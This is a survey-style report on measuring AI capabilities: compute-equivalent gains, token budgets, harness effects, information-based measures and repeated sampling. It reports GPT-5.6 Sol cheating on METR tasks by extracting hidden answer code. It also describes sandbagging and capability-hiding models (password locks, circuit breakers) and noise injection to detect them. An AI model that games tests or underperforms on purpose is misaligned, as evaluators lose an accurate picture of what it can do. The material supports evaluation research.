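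### Expressing a method effect as training compute

To compare gains on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues convert them into training compute. They take the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the enhancement. Then they estimate C', the compute needed to train a model that reaches the enhanced score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C. A gain of 5 means that the method raises the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would.

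In terms of the four cells, this compares a small model with the enhancement to a large one without it. One of their examples is AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems. With a set of enhancements, its version with 300 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) solved 7.5% of the problems, while the version with a billion parameters solved 6.7% without them. The larger version took about six times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 6. The larger version solved 12.2% with the enhancements, but the calculation doesn't use this fourth kind of result. Davidson and colleagues say that gains from methods and gains from scale may compound in complicated ways, which they don't try to quantify.

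Often no pair of models allows such a direct comparison, so the estimate depends on a curve relating score to training compute. For instance, one team improved a model that rates solutions to mathematics problems by training it on human judgements of each step, which raised the score by 8 points. In the same study, about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

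The exponent makes the measure very sensitive where extra training compute does little for the score. Minerva, a Google model, shows this well. Its developers fine-tuned it on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for the two steps differ enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning and majority voting |
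|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |

Majority voting multiplied the compute-equivalent gain by 1.2 on GSM8K and by about 700 on MATH (the second column divided by the first). Davidson and colleagues think that some of these figures are implausibly high and that the straight-line assumption is probably failing. A large gain can mean that the method is powerful, or that extra training compute was a poor way to improve at that task.

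An assessor should therefore be careful about multiplying factors from different studies, especially since the gains from two methods may overlap. Most of the surveyed studies also measured a method against a baseline their authors had chosen, often on benchmarks where the method did well. The survey is decent evidence that cheap methods can matter as much as a much larger training run, but weak evidence for the size of a particular allowance.

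### The same models with more tokens

Since late 2025, much of the evidence on re-testing has come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has been raising the token budgets of its tests. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models far larger budgets than such tests normally allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

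An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If an assessor stops at 2.5 million tokens, the successes they miss are therefore mostly elicitation shortfall, because even a lone criminal could have paid for the longer runs at the time of the assessment. Those successes would count as post-release enhancement only for an attacker who couldn't spend tens of dollars on an attempt, and it is hard to see such an attacker as a serious threat. Evaluators face higher total costs because they have to run many tasks several times each.

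AISI also changed its method to make use of the larger budget. It gave the models a compaction tool, which summarises earlier work so that a long run still fits in the amount of text a model can read at once. A model that can no longer read its earlier work may gain little from another 40 million tokens, so part of the apparent budget effect could be an interaction between budget and scaffold. AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much the scaffold and the model each contributed.

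AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows the effect in time horizons, defined here as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models at the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the effect of resources depends on the checkpoint. An assessor who estimates a budget allowance from last year's model will probably set it too low for this year's.

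The interaction also affects forecasts. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling took about five-eighths as long. The estimated speed of progress therefore depends on the token budget. Because this trend runs across successive models, it doesn't belong in either allowance for a single checkpoint.

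AISI reasonably keeps the lower limit in some of its work so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often on its shorter cyber tasks that it can't calculate a horizon. AISI points out that these scores understate what a model can do. The danger is that someone else will take one from a trend chart and use it as the measured score in a safety assessment.

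A different AISI study covers three of the four combinations of model and token budget. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack with 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8 with the same budget. AISI later reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with 100 million tokens, but it ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million. Switching to the newer model at the smaller budget therefore added about 8 steps, and giving the newer model the larger budget added about 6 more. It is unknown how many of those 6 steps GPT-4o would also have gained with the larger budget, though AISI's other results suggest few.

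A study with all the cells filled in came in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, three successive releases from each, on five benchmarks in the same scaffold. They ran each model five times per task without telling it whether its answers were correct, and five times with that feedback. Because they recorded when each success occurred, they could read off the scores at any smaller budget from the same runs. Average gains from the largest budget that published tests typically use were as follows:

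| Benchmark | Typical budget | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

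The two larger gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The small gains on the two software benchmarks came from at most doubling the typical budget, which was already large. AISI reports gains of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, 600 times the typical budget added almost nothing. A single budget allowance for all kinds of task would be too large for some and too small for others.

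On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The relevant figure depends on the danger being assessed. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether the attack has worked, while someone asking for advice in an unfamiliar subject may be unable to tell whether it is right. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback and later changed its answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most of the benchmarks. That difference comes from the scoring, so an allowance for later methods should not include it.

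### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On one day in September 2026, the same checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses, programs that present the games to a model and pass its moves back. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

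Both methods were available that day, so none of the difference is post-release enhancement. Someone who used the Standard score to judge what Astra could do would have an elicitation shortfall of about 37 points. The weights were the same, but the two best scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. At the maximum setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize tested six settings in each harness, and the two extremes make up a real four-cell grid:

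| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From the top-left score of 35.2%, maximum effort alone adds 27.5 points and the better harness, the Adapter, alone adds 61.5. Adding both gains would give 124.2%, but the actual score with both is 98.6%, so the interaction is about minus 26 points. Maximum effort adds 27.5 points if the evaluator raises it first, but only 1.9 if the evaluator changes the harness first. The average of the two, 14.7 points, doesn't describe its effect in either harness. Part of the negative interaction comes from the 100% ceiling, since the Adapter alone leaves only 3.3 points to gain.

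The effort setting is also an unreliable guide to the resources used. In the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098. The "low" setting scored 17.5%, half the score of the run with no reasoning effort. An evaluator who extrapolated from two or three settings could easily have forecast the wrong direction.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history,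 as OpenAI already did in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The gap between the two scores was therefore also elicitation shortfall, at least for anyone who wanted to know what Sol could do in OpenAI's ordinary products. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Leaving them out is sensible for ranking models but a poor way to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, because people who misuse a model have no reason to avoid settings that improve its performance.

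When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses and that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the Adapter added another 37. Calculating the harness's contribution first would require Sol's official score with the Adapter. If the Adapter had roughly tripled Sol's score, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, Sol would have reached about 22%, which would attribute 15 points to the harness and 77 to the model. On that estimate, the new model accounts for most of the gain in either order, so the outlet's headline goes too far, though its complaint about the comparison is right. Only the 15 points would matter to an assessor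 of Sol, since Astra is a different model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on two simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the first network, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It could not complete the second, "Cooling Tower". AISI then received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

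AISI attributes the difference to the checkpoint, though a reader who compared the two results might think that testers had found a better way to use the model, because its name stayed the same. AISI warns that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates, but it doesn't describe what Anthropic changed. An assessor of the first checkpoint could not have found the extra successes by testing harder, and these results don't show that outsiders could have added them with a new scaffold. The gain therefore belongs in neither of the first checkpoint's allowances, unless the developer updates the model without a new assessment.

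With only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time, even if both checkpoints were equally good. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely, but the size of that improvement remains uncertain. Both checkpoints may also be better than these results show, because AISI stopped at 100 million tokens while the first version's performance was still rising.

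### When the test or the scoring changes

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks, which changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic the previous November, to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower the Opus 4.5 estimate to 256 minutes. Neither change involved altering the model or finding a better way of using it.

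If an assessor had compared Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks with a later result on the new ones, the effect of changing the tasks would have looked like part of an elicitation shortfall or a post-release enhancement. Running an unchanged checkpoint in its old scaffold on both sets of tasks shows how much of the difference comes from the tasks. But a single checkpoint is only a rough guide, because new tasks can raise the estimate for one model and lower it for another.

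With GPT-5.6 Sol, even the answers stayed the same. When METR (2026) measured its time horizon, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
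|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which makes the middle estimate very uncertain. 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought Sol was not significantly more capable in software and research than the best existing models.

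The right scoring rule depends on which ability the threshold is about. For a threshold about automated research, an assessor should count stealing the answer key as a failure, because it doesn't show that the model can do a week of research. For a threshold about breaking into computer systems, some of the same behaviour might be evidence of the dangerous ability. An assessor who switches between these rules will see a large gain or loss that neither allowance should cover.

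The usual rule of marking cheating attempts as failures can also hide an elicitation shortfall, because METR does not learn whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. If a clearer instruction led Sol to solve some of those tasks within the rules, the horizon would rise above 11.3 hours because of a better prompt, which the testers could have written at the time of the assessment. Checking this would require new runs with the same checkpoint, tasks and budget, since re-scoring the old runs cannot show what the model would have done without cheating.

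## Measuring how much information an enhancement adds

A re-test with the same checkpoint, tasks and budget can show that a new method added 15 points, but not whether the method brought out something the weights already contained or put something new into them. Some researchers have tried to settle this by counting how many bits of information the enhancement adds. If a few bits are enough to raise the score, the model must already have had most of what it needed, so the capability was latent. If it takes millions of bits, the enhancement probably supplied much of the capability.

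Two research groups turned this idea into formal measures in 2026. Excess description length (EDL) measures the generalizable information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the right answer probability p, an efficient code can transmit that answer in −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. This code length is also the model's loss on the example, the quantity that training reduces.

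Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. She wants him to end up with the same trained model as hers. Sending him billions of weights would be expensive, so she sends the answers:

1. Both run the current model on the next question. Alice uses the model's probabilities to encode the right answer, and sends Bob the code.
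2. Bob uses the same probabilities to decode it.
3. Both train their copies on the question and its answer, so the copies stay identical.
4. They go on to the next question, until there are none left.

Bob can then make as many further passes through the data as Alice did, without another message. The whole transmission costs the sum of the losses on the first pass. Some of those bits never became part of the model's knowledge, because even the trained model is unsure about new questions. EDL therefore subtracts what the final model would still need for the same number of new examples:

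EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples from the same source. In this invented case, two models train on the same four examples:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on example 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Loss on example 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
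| Loss on example 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Loss on example 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of first-pass losses | 4.5 | 9 |
| Four times the final test loss of 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| EDL | 2.5 bits | 7 bits |

Model B needed more passes to reach a test loss of 0.5. The two models performed equally badly before training and improved by the same amount, so comparing their performance before and after would not distinguish them. But Model A needed only one example to reach that loss, which suggests that it already had the capability. A real estimate would need far more than four examples, because the sum depends on their order.

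EDL leaves out anything the model merely memorises. Suppose each answer is one of four options picked at random. No model can do better than 2 bits per answer on examples it hasn't seen, so the first pass over four examples takes 8 bits. The final model would also need 8 bits for four new examples, so EDL is zero. Researchers can use this as a control by shuffling the answers in a real dataset. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL then fell to nearly zero.

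The memorised part can be large. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. According to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters can store at least 2 bits of incompressible data per trainable parameter. A typical adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million trainable parameters, so it could hold about 10 megabytes of memorised data that would not add to its EDL.

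### How elicitation differs from teaching

Donoway and colleagues call fine-tuning elicitation when it brings out a latent capability, and teaching when the capability was absent. They expect the two to respond differently to more data. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start as the dataset grows. Model A, for instance, has nothing more to learn after its first example, so its EDL stays at 2.5 bits however many examples follow. That is 0.625 bits per example with 4 examples and 0.025 with 100.

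A single example can be enough if the model only has to find out which task it is supposed to do. Say it has eight equally likely interpretations of a yes-or-no task, and for the first question only one of them gives "yes". The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If the answer is "yes", it costs 3 bits and rules out the other seven interpretations. (One of the paper's propositions caps the contribution of a yes-or-no answer at 1 bit. This is correct on average but not for an answer as improbable as this one.)

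In teaching, EDL per example may rise before it falls. Donoway and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a task consists of K separate concepts, and the learner must see each one at least once. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits on every question about it, then on average:

EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit each, this gives:

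| Training examples | EDL per example | Total EDL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.26 | 26 |
| 179 | 0.30 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |

The first few examples contribute little because most test questions are about concepts that the learner hasn't seen yet. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, when the learner has seen about 83 of the 100 concepts. Later examples mostly repeat what it already knows.

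This makes a falling curve weak evidence of elicitation. An evaluator whose smallest dataset had 200 examples would see only the falling part of this curve and might conclude that the capability was latent. Answer format can also mislead. A model may pick up a phrase such as "The answer is" from a handful of examples, so that EDL is high at first and then falls, even if the model has learned nothing about the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it. A clear rise is more informative because it is hard to explain if the model could already do the task.

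The theoretical paper summarises tests of these predictions on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. The full experiments are in a companion paper, very likely *Bits That Count*. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. For many tasks, a few bits from a single example were enough to achieve a large part of the model's best performance.

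Donoway and colleagues report a result that looks like a cutoff for latent capability. Adapters started to do worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than a certain amount of EDL per trainable parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, that is 50 to 500 kilobytes for elicitation and over 5 megabytes for teaching.

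These figures show when an adapter is too small, but they don't measure how much information makes a capability new. To apply them, an evaluator would have to shrink the adapter until it fell behind full fine-tuning, then measure how many bits per parameter it had absorbed. A result of 0.3 would lie between the two ranges. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations and their theoretical basis as an open question. If an adapter can memorise 2 bits per parameter, lack of storage alone can't explain why it falls behind at 0.1. Storage also depends on which layers the parameters are in. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that the same number of parameters stored 1.5 times as much in one type of layer as in another, and that the ratio was over four in one small Qwen model.

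The best evidence that the EDL patterns reflect prior knowledge comes from an experiment in which the researchers first taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern instead, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

This result also suggests that someone who trains a model in two stages and measures only the second could mistake a capability they added in the first stage for a latent one. A measurement of what an enhancement added to a released model has to include all the training since the checkpoint the assessor tested.

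The amount of information an enhancement needs to add also depends on how much of the gain one wants. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured this by the number of parameters that training has to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes. Both are tiny compared with the model, but closing 95% of the gap took around a hundred times as much information as closing up to half of it.

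### Task complexity

EDL needs training data, so it doesn't apply to an enhancement that only changes the prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that covers both prompts and fine-tuning. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in its initial training, and that later training mostly teaches it what form its answers should take. Supporters had variously argued that adapting a model takes few examples, few parameters or just a good prompt. Critics replied that a few examples seldom get a model to its best score. Both sides could be right, because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

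Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. They then define three quantities for a target score δ:

- C(T_δ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task on average.
- C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model whose weights are θ.
- I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about reaching that score.

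A program that solves 90% of a set of school word problems without a model would have to include everything it needs to understand English and do the arithmetic, but if it can use a good model, it might only have to include a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many complex tasks of practical interest once it can use a pre-trained model.

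No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers wrote many programs and took the shortest one that reached each score, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained the weights of an adapter. Prompts tended to give the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium ones and adapters for long ones.

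The programs were surprisingly short. Without any adaptation, the three pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A script that ran an unchanged model took 2,952 bits, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more, or less than 200 bytes. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a single ImageNet photograph, was some 275 times as long and added about 6 points, bringing the score to 78.4%. Much longer programs did not improve substantially on that score.

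Neither program shows that the capability was "latent" or "new", because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff. They see no principled way to choose one program length and one score at which adaptation would count as superficial, so they report the whole curve. An assessor who calls a capability latent because it took only 151 kilobytes is therefore using a cutoff of their own.

The curve also depends on the checkpoint. Post-training raised the best scores somewhat, but its much larger effect was to shorten the program needed to reach them. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K, and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". After post-training, program length made little difference beyond about 1 kilobyte. This may be partly because the developers included training data for both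 tests in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran two other tests to separate this effect.

The information is still necessary after post-training, but it is now in the weights. Olmo 3's developers used about 45 billion tokens for post-training, and someone who starts from the finished model doesn't have to supply that information again. A capability can therefore need a long program at one checkpoint and a short prompt at the next, so an assessor can't apply a complexity estimate for one checkpoint to the other.

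Because every estimate is an upper limit, finding a short program is stronger evidence than failing to find one, since a short program may exist that nobody has found. For example, an earlier group defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could do when they retrained only its last layer, and concluded that reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs that were shorter and more accurate than those this method produced.

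The same change to a model can also have descriptions of very different lengths. One technique compresses the difference between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter, which would be about 3 billion bits for the smallest model in the study. But the GSM8K training dataset takes up only about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the fine-tuning is about a hundred times shorter. An estimate based on the compressed weights would greatly overstate how much new information the enhancement added.

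An elicitation shortfall has the same weakness. Testers can show that a higher score was possible by getting one, but they can't show that no higher score was possible. If someone later finds a shorter program, a capability that had seemed to need teaching will turn out to have needed little added information.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can check a test for latent capability by trying it on a model with a deliberately hidden capability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues did this with password-locked models, which they trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the full capability without the password. Fine-tuning on one kind of task could also unlock others, even some locked with a different password. When there were no demonstrations, reinforcement learning,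 which needs only a way to score the model's attempts, often worked, though less reliably.

Those results now serve mainly as a baseline, because a password lock may be unusually easy to remove. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models that hide their capabilities more robustly by adapting circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts on an unwanted kind of output. Better prompts still revealed what these models could do on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning revealed it on a programming task. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on that task would have wrongly concluded that the capability was absent.

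Adding random noise to a model's weights can test for hidden capabilities without giving the model any information about the task. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) tried this with various amounts of noise in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. An ordinary model gets steadily worse as the noise increases, but a model that is underperforming on purpose may improve, presumably because the noise disrupts whatever is holding it back. In one setting, they recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, which had been underperforming without any instruction to do so.

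Random numbers contain no facts about chemistry or programming, so any improvement beyond chance must come from what the model already had. Choosing the best of 1,000 noisy versions adds at most about 10 bits of information. The test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, because noise will worsen both a model that lacks the capability and one that needs a better scaffold to show it.

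Tests of whether fine-tuning adds information are cleaner for facts than for skills. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After applying unlearning to a model, they fine-tuned it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked it about others that nobody could guess from the first set. If the untaught facts came back, the unlearning method had only made them harder to reach. Much of the supposedly lost knowledge came back with the methods they tested.

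The test is convincing because the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers. Much like random labels, the facts in the training set don't help predict the held-out ones, so a model that had lost the facts should have an EDL of about zero, apart from what it learns about the format of the answers. A clearly positive value would mean the facts were still in the weights.

Keeping the answers out of the training data is much harder with skills. A model trained on a hundred multiplications will get better at others, whether it is learning to multiply for the first time or recovering an ability it already had. Donoway and colleagues therefore have to infer prior knowledge from how much data the model needs and how the curve changes as they add more.

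### What the bits leave out

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model. In the table of invented losses, Model B could be Model A with a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much the weights change after each example. With smaller steps, the model takes longer to improve, so its losses on later answers in the first pass are higher, and EDL rises from 2.5 to 7 bits even though the model started with the same knowledge. A high learning rate can also raise EDL by making the early predictions worse. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, since training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. An assessor can therefore compare two EDL figures only if the same training method produced both.

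The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work. The existing figures may not carry over, because the two kinds of training can leave different amounts of information in models that perform equally well. At the same accuracy in the adapter experiments, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It also stored most of the bits of some secrets the researchers had planted in the data, while GRPO stored none of them.

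Even where the theory applies, an evaluator can't calculate EDL without a training set and a test set, and somebody has to supply the correct answers for both. For the most worrying capabilities, there may be few demonstrations, or none if the model is better at the task than any person.

Task complexity avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out how hard the program was to find, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they measure only the final program and not the procedure that produced it. "Let's think step by step" is 24 characters long, or 192 bits without compression, so by this measure it improved GPT-3 with little added information even before anyone published it. Even a short message can be extremely hard to find by blind search, because there are about 10¹⁵ different 50-bit messages and each additional bit doubles the number.

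The measure also doesn't count the code in software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs can use. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all Python libraries as part of the machine that runs the program. This is sensible for comparing ways of adapting a model, since they all rely on the same few packages. But if someone published a powerful new scaffold as a library a year after a model's release, a program could load it with one line of code, and the measure would count a major advance as a few dozen bytes. The researchers acknowledge that people could abuse the rule by moving a whole program into a library, and they avoided doing so.

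They also prove that changing the machine alters every task's complexity by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant can be as large as the software that differs between the two machines. If the new scaffold is 50 megabytes, a constant of that size makes it pointless to compare programs of a few kilobytes. An assessor could prevent this by fixing the list of libraries that don't count toward a program's length at the assessment date. The scaffold would then count in full, although much of it might be routine code that has little to do with the gain.

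Task complexity also doesn't count running time. Raising a token limit changes only a few characters in a script, but in AISI's tests it let some models complete much longer tasks. A short program could also sample a million answers or train a model on its own output for a year. Task complexity is therefore a poor guide to a model's accessible support, the behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget.

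The amount of information and the date of a method are separate questions, and only the date, together with the stated budget, decides which allowance a gain belongs in:

| | Testers could have used it on the day, within their budget | It became available later |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | A few examples that remove refusals: shortfall | A newly discovered prompt: enhancement |
| Much information | Fine-tuning on a large existing dataset: shortfall | Fine-tuning on data that somebody has since collected: enhancement |

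An assessor who treats every latent capability as shortfall will wrongly include the newly discovered prompt. If the forecast of later methods already includes better prompts, the assessor counts that gain twice. An assessor who treats everything new to the model as enhancement will wrongly exclude the existing dataset from shortfall, and will miss its gain altogether if the forecast covers only methods that nobody has invented yet.

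The measures are more useful for judging who could produce a gain once the method is known. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while teaching a new one takes more information and is more predictable. If a few examples are enough, anyone who can fine-tune the model can copy the result as soon as they hear of it. If the gain takes hundreds of thousands of examples, the developer may be able to watch for anyone collecting them, but only until that person publishes the dataset or the finished adapter.

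## Repeated sampling and the dispute over reinforcement learning

A second test for latent capability is to let the model attempt the same task many times, which requires no training data or search for short programs. Unlike greedy decoding, sampling each token at random according to its probability can produce different answers to the same prompt, so a model that fails at first may succeed on its fiftieth attempt. If it sometimes succeeds without any change to its weights or the prompt, it already had the capability in some sense.

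Researchers have used this test mostly in a dispute about reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in reasoning models. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, while others think it adds abilities. If it only improves reliability, heavy sampling before release would give an assessor a rough idea of which tasks the model could do reliably after more reinforcement learning.

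### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 0.2% of the time looks incapable of it in an ordinary test, but given 1,000 attempts it has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
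| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

Testers don't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They generated n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and calculated:

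pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those sets with no correct attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and one is correct. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 126 leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simpler formula with p = 10% would give 41%. The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its tasks.

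Giving a model more attempts at each problem can greatly increase the share it solves. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised an open model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score of any system at the time was 43%.

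Two models with the same pass@1 can have different scores at larger k. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. A training method can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 in the same model. Scores also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

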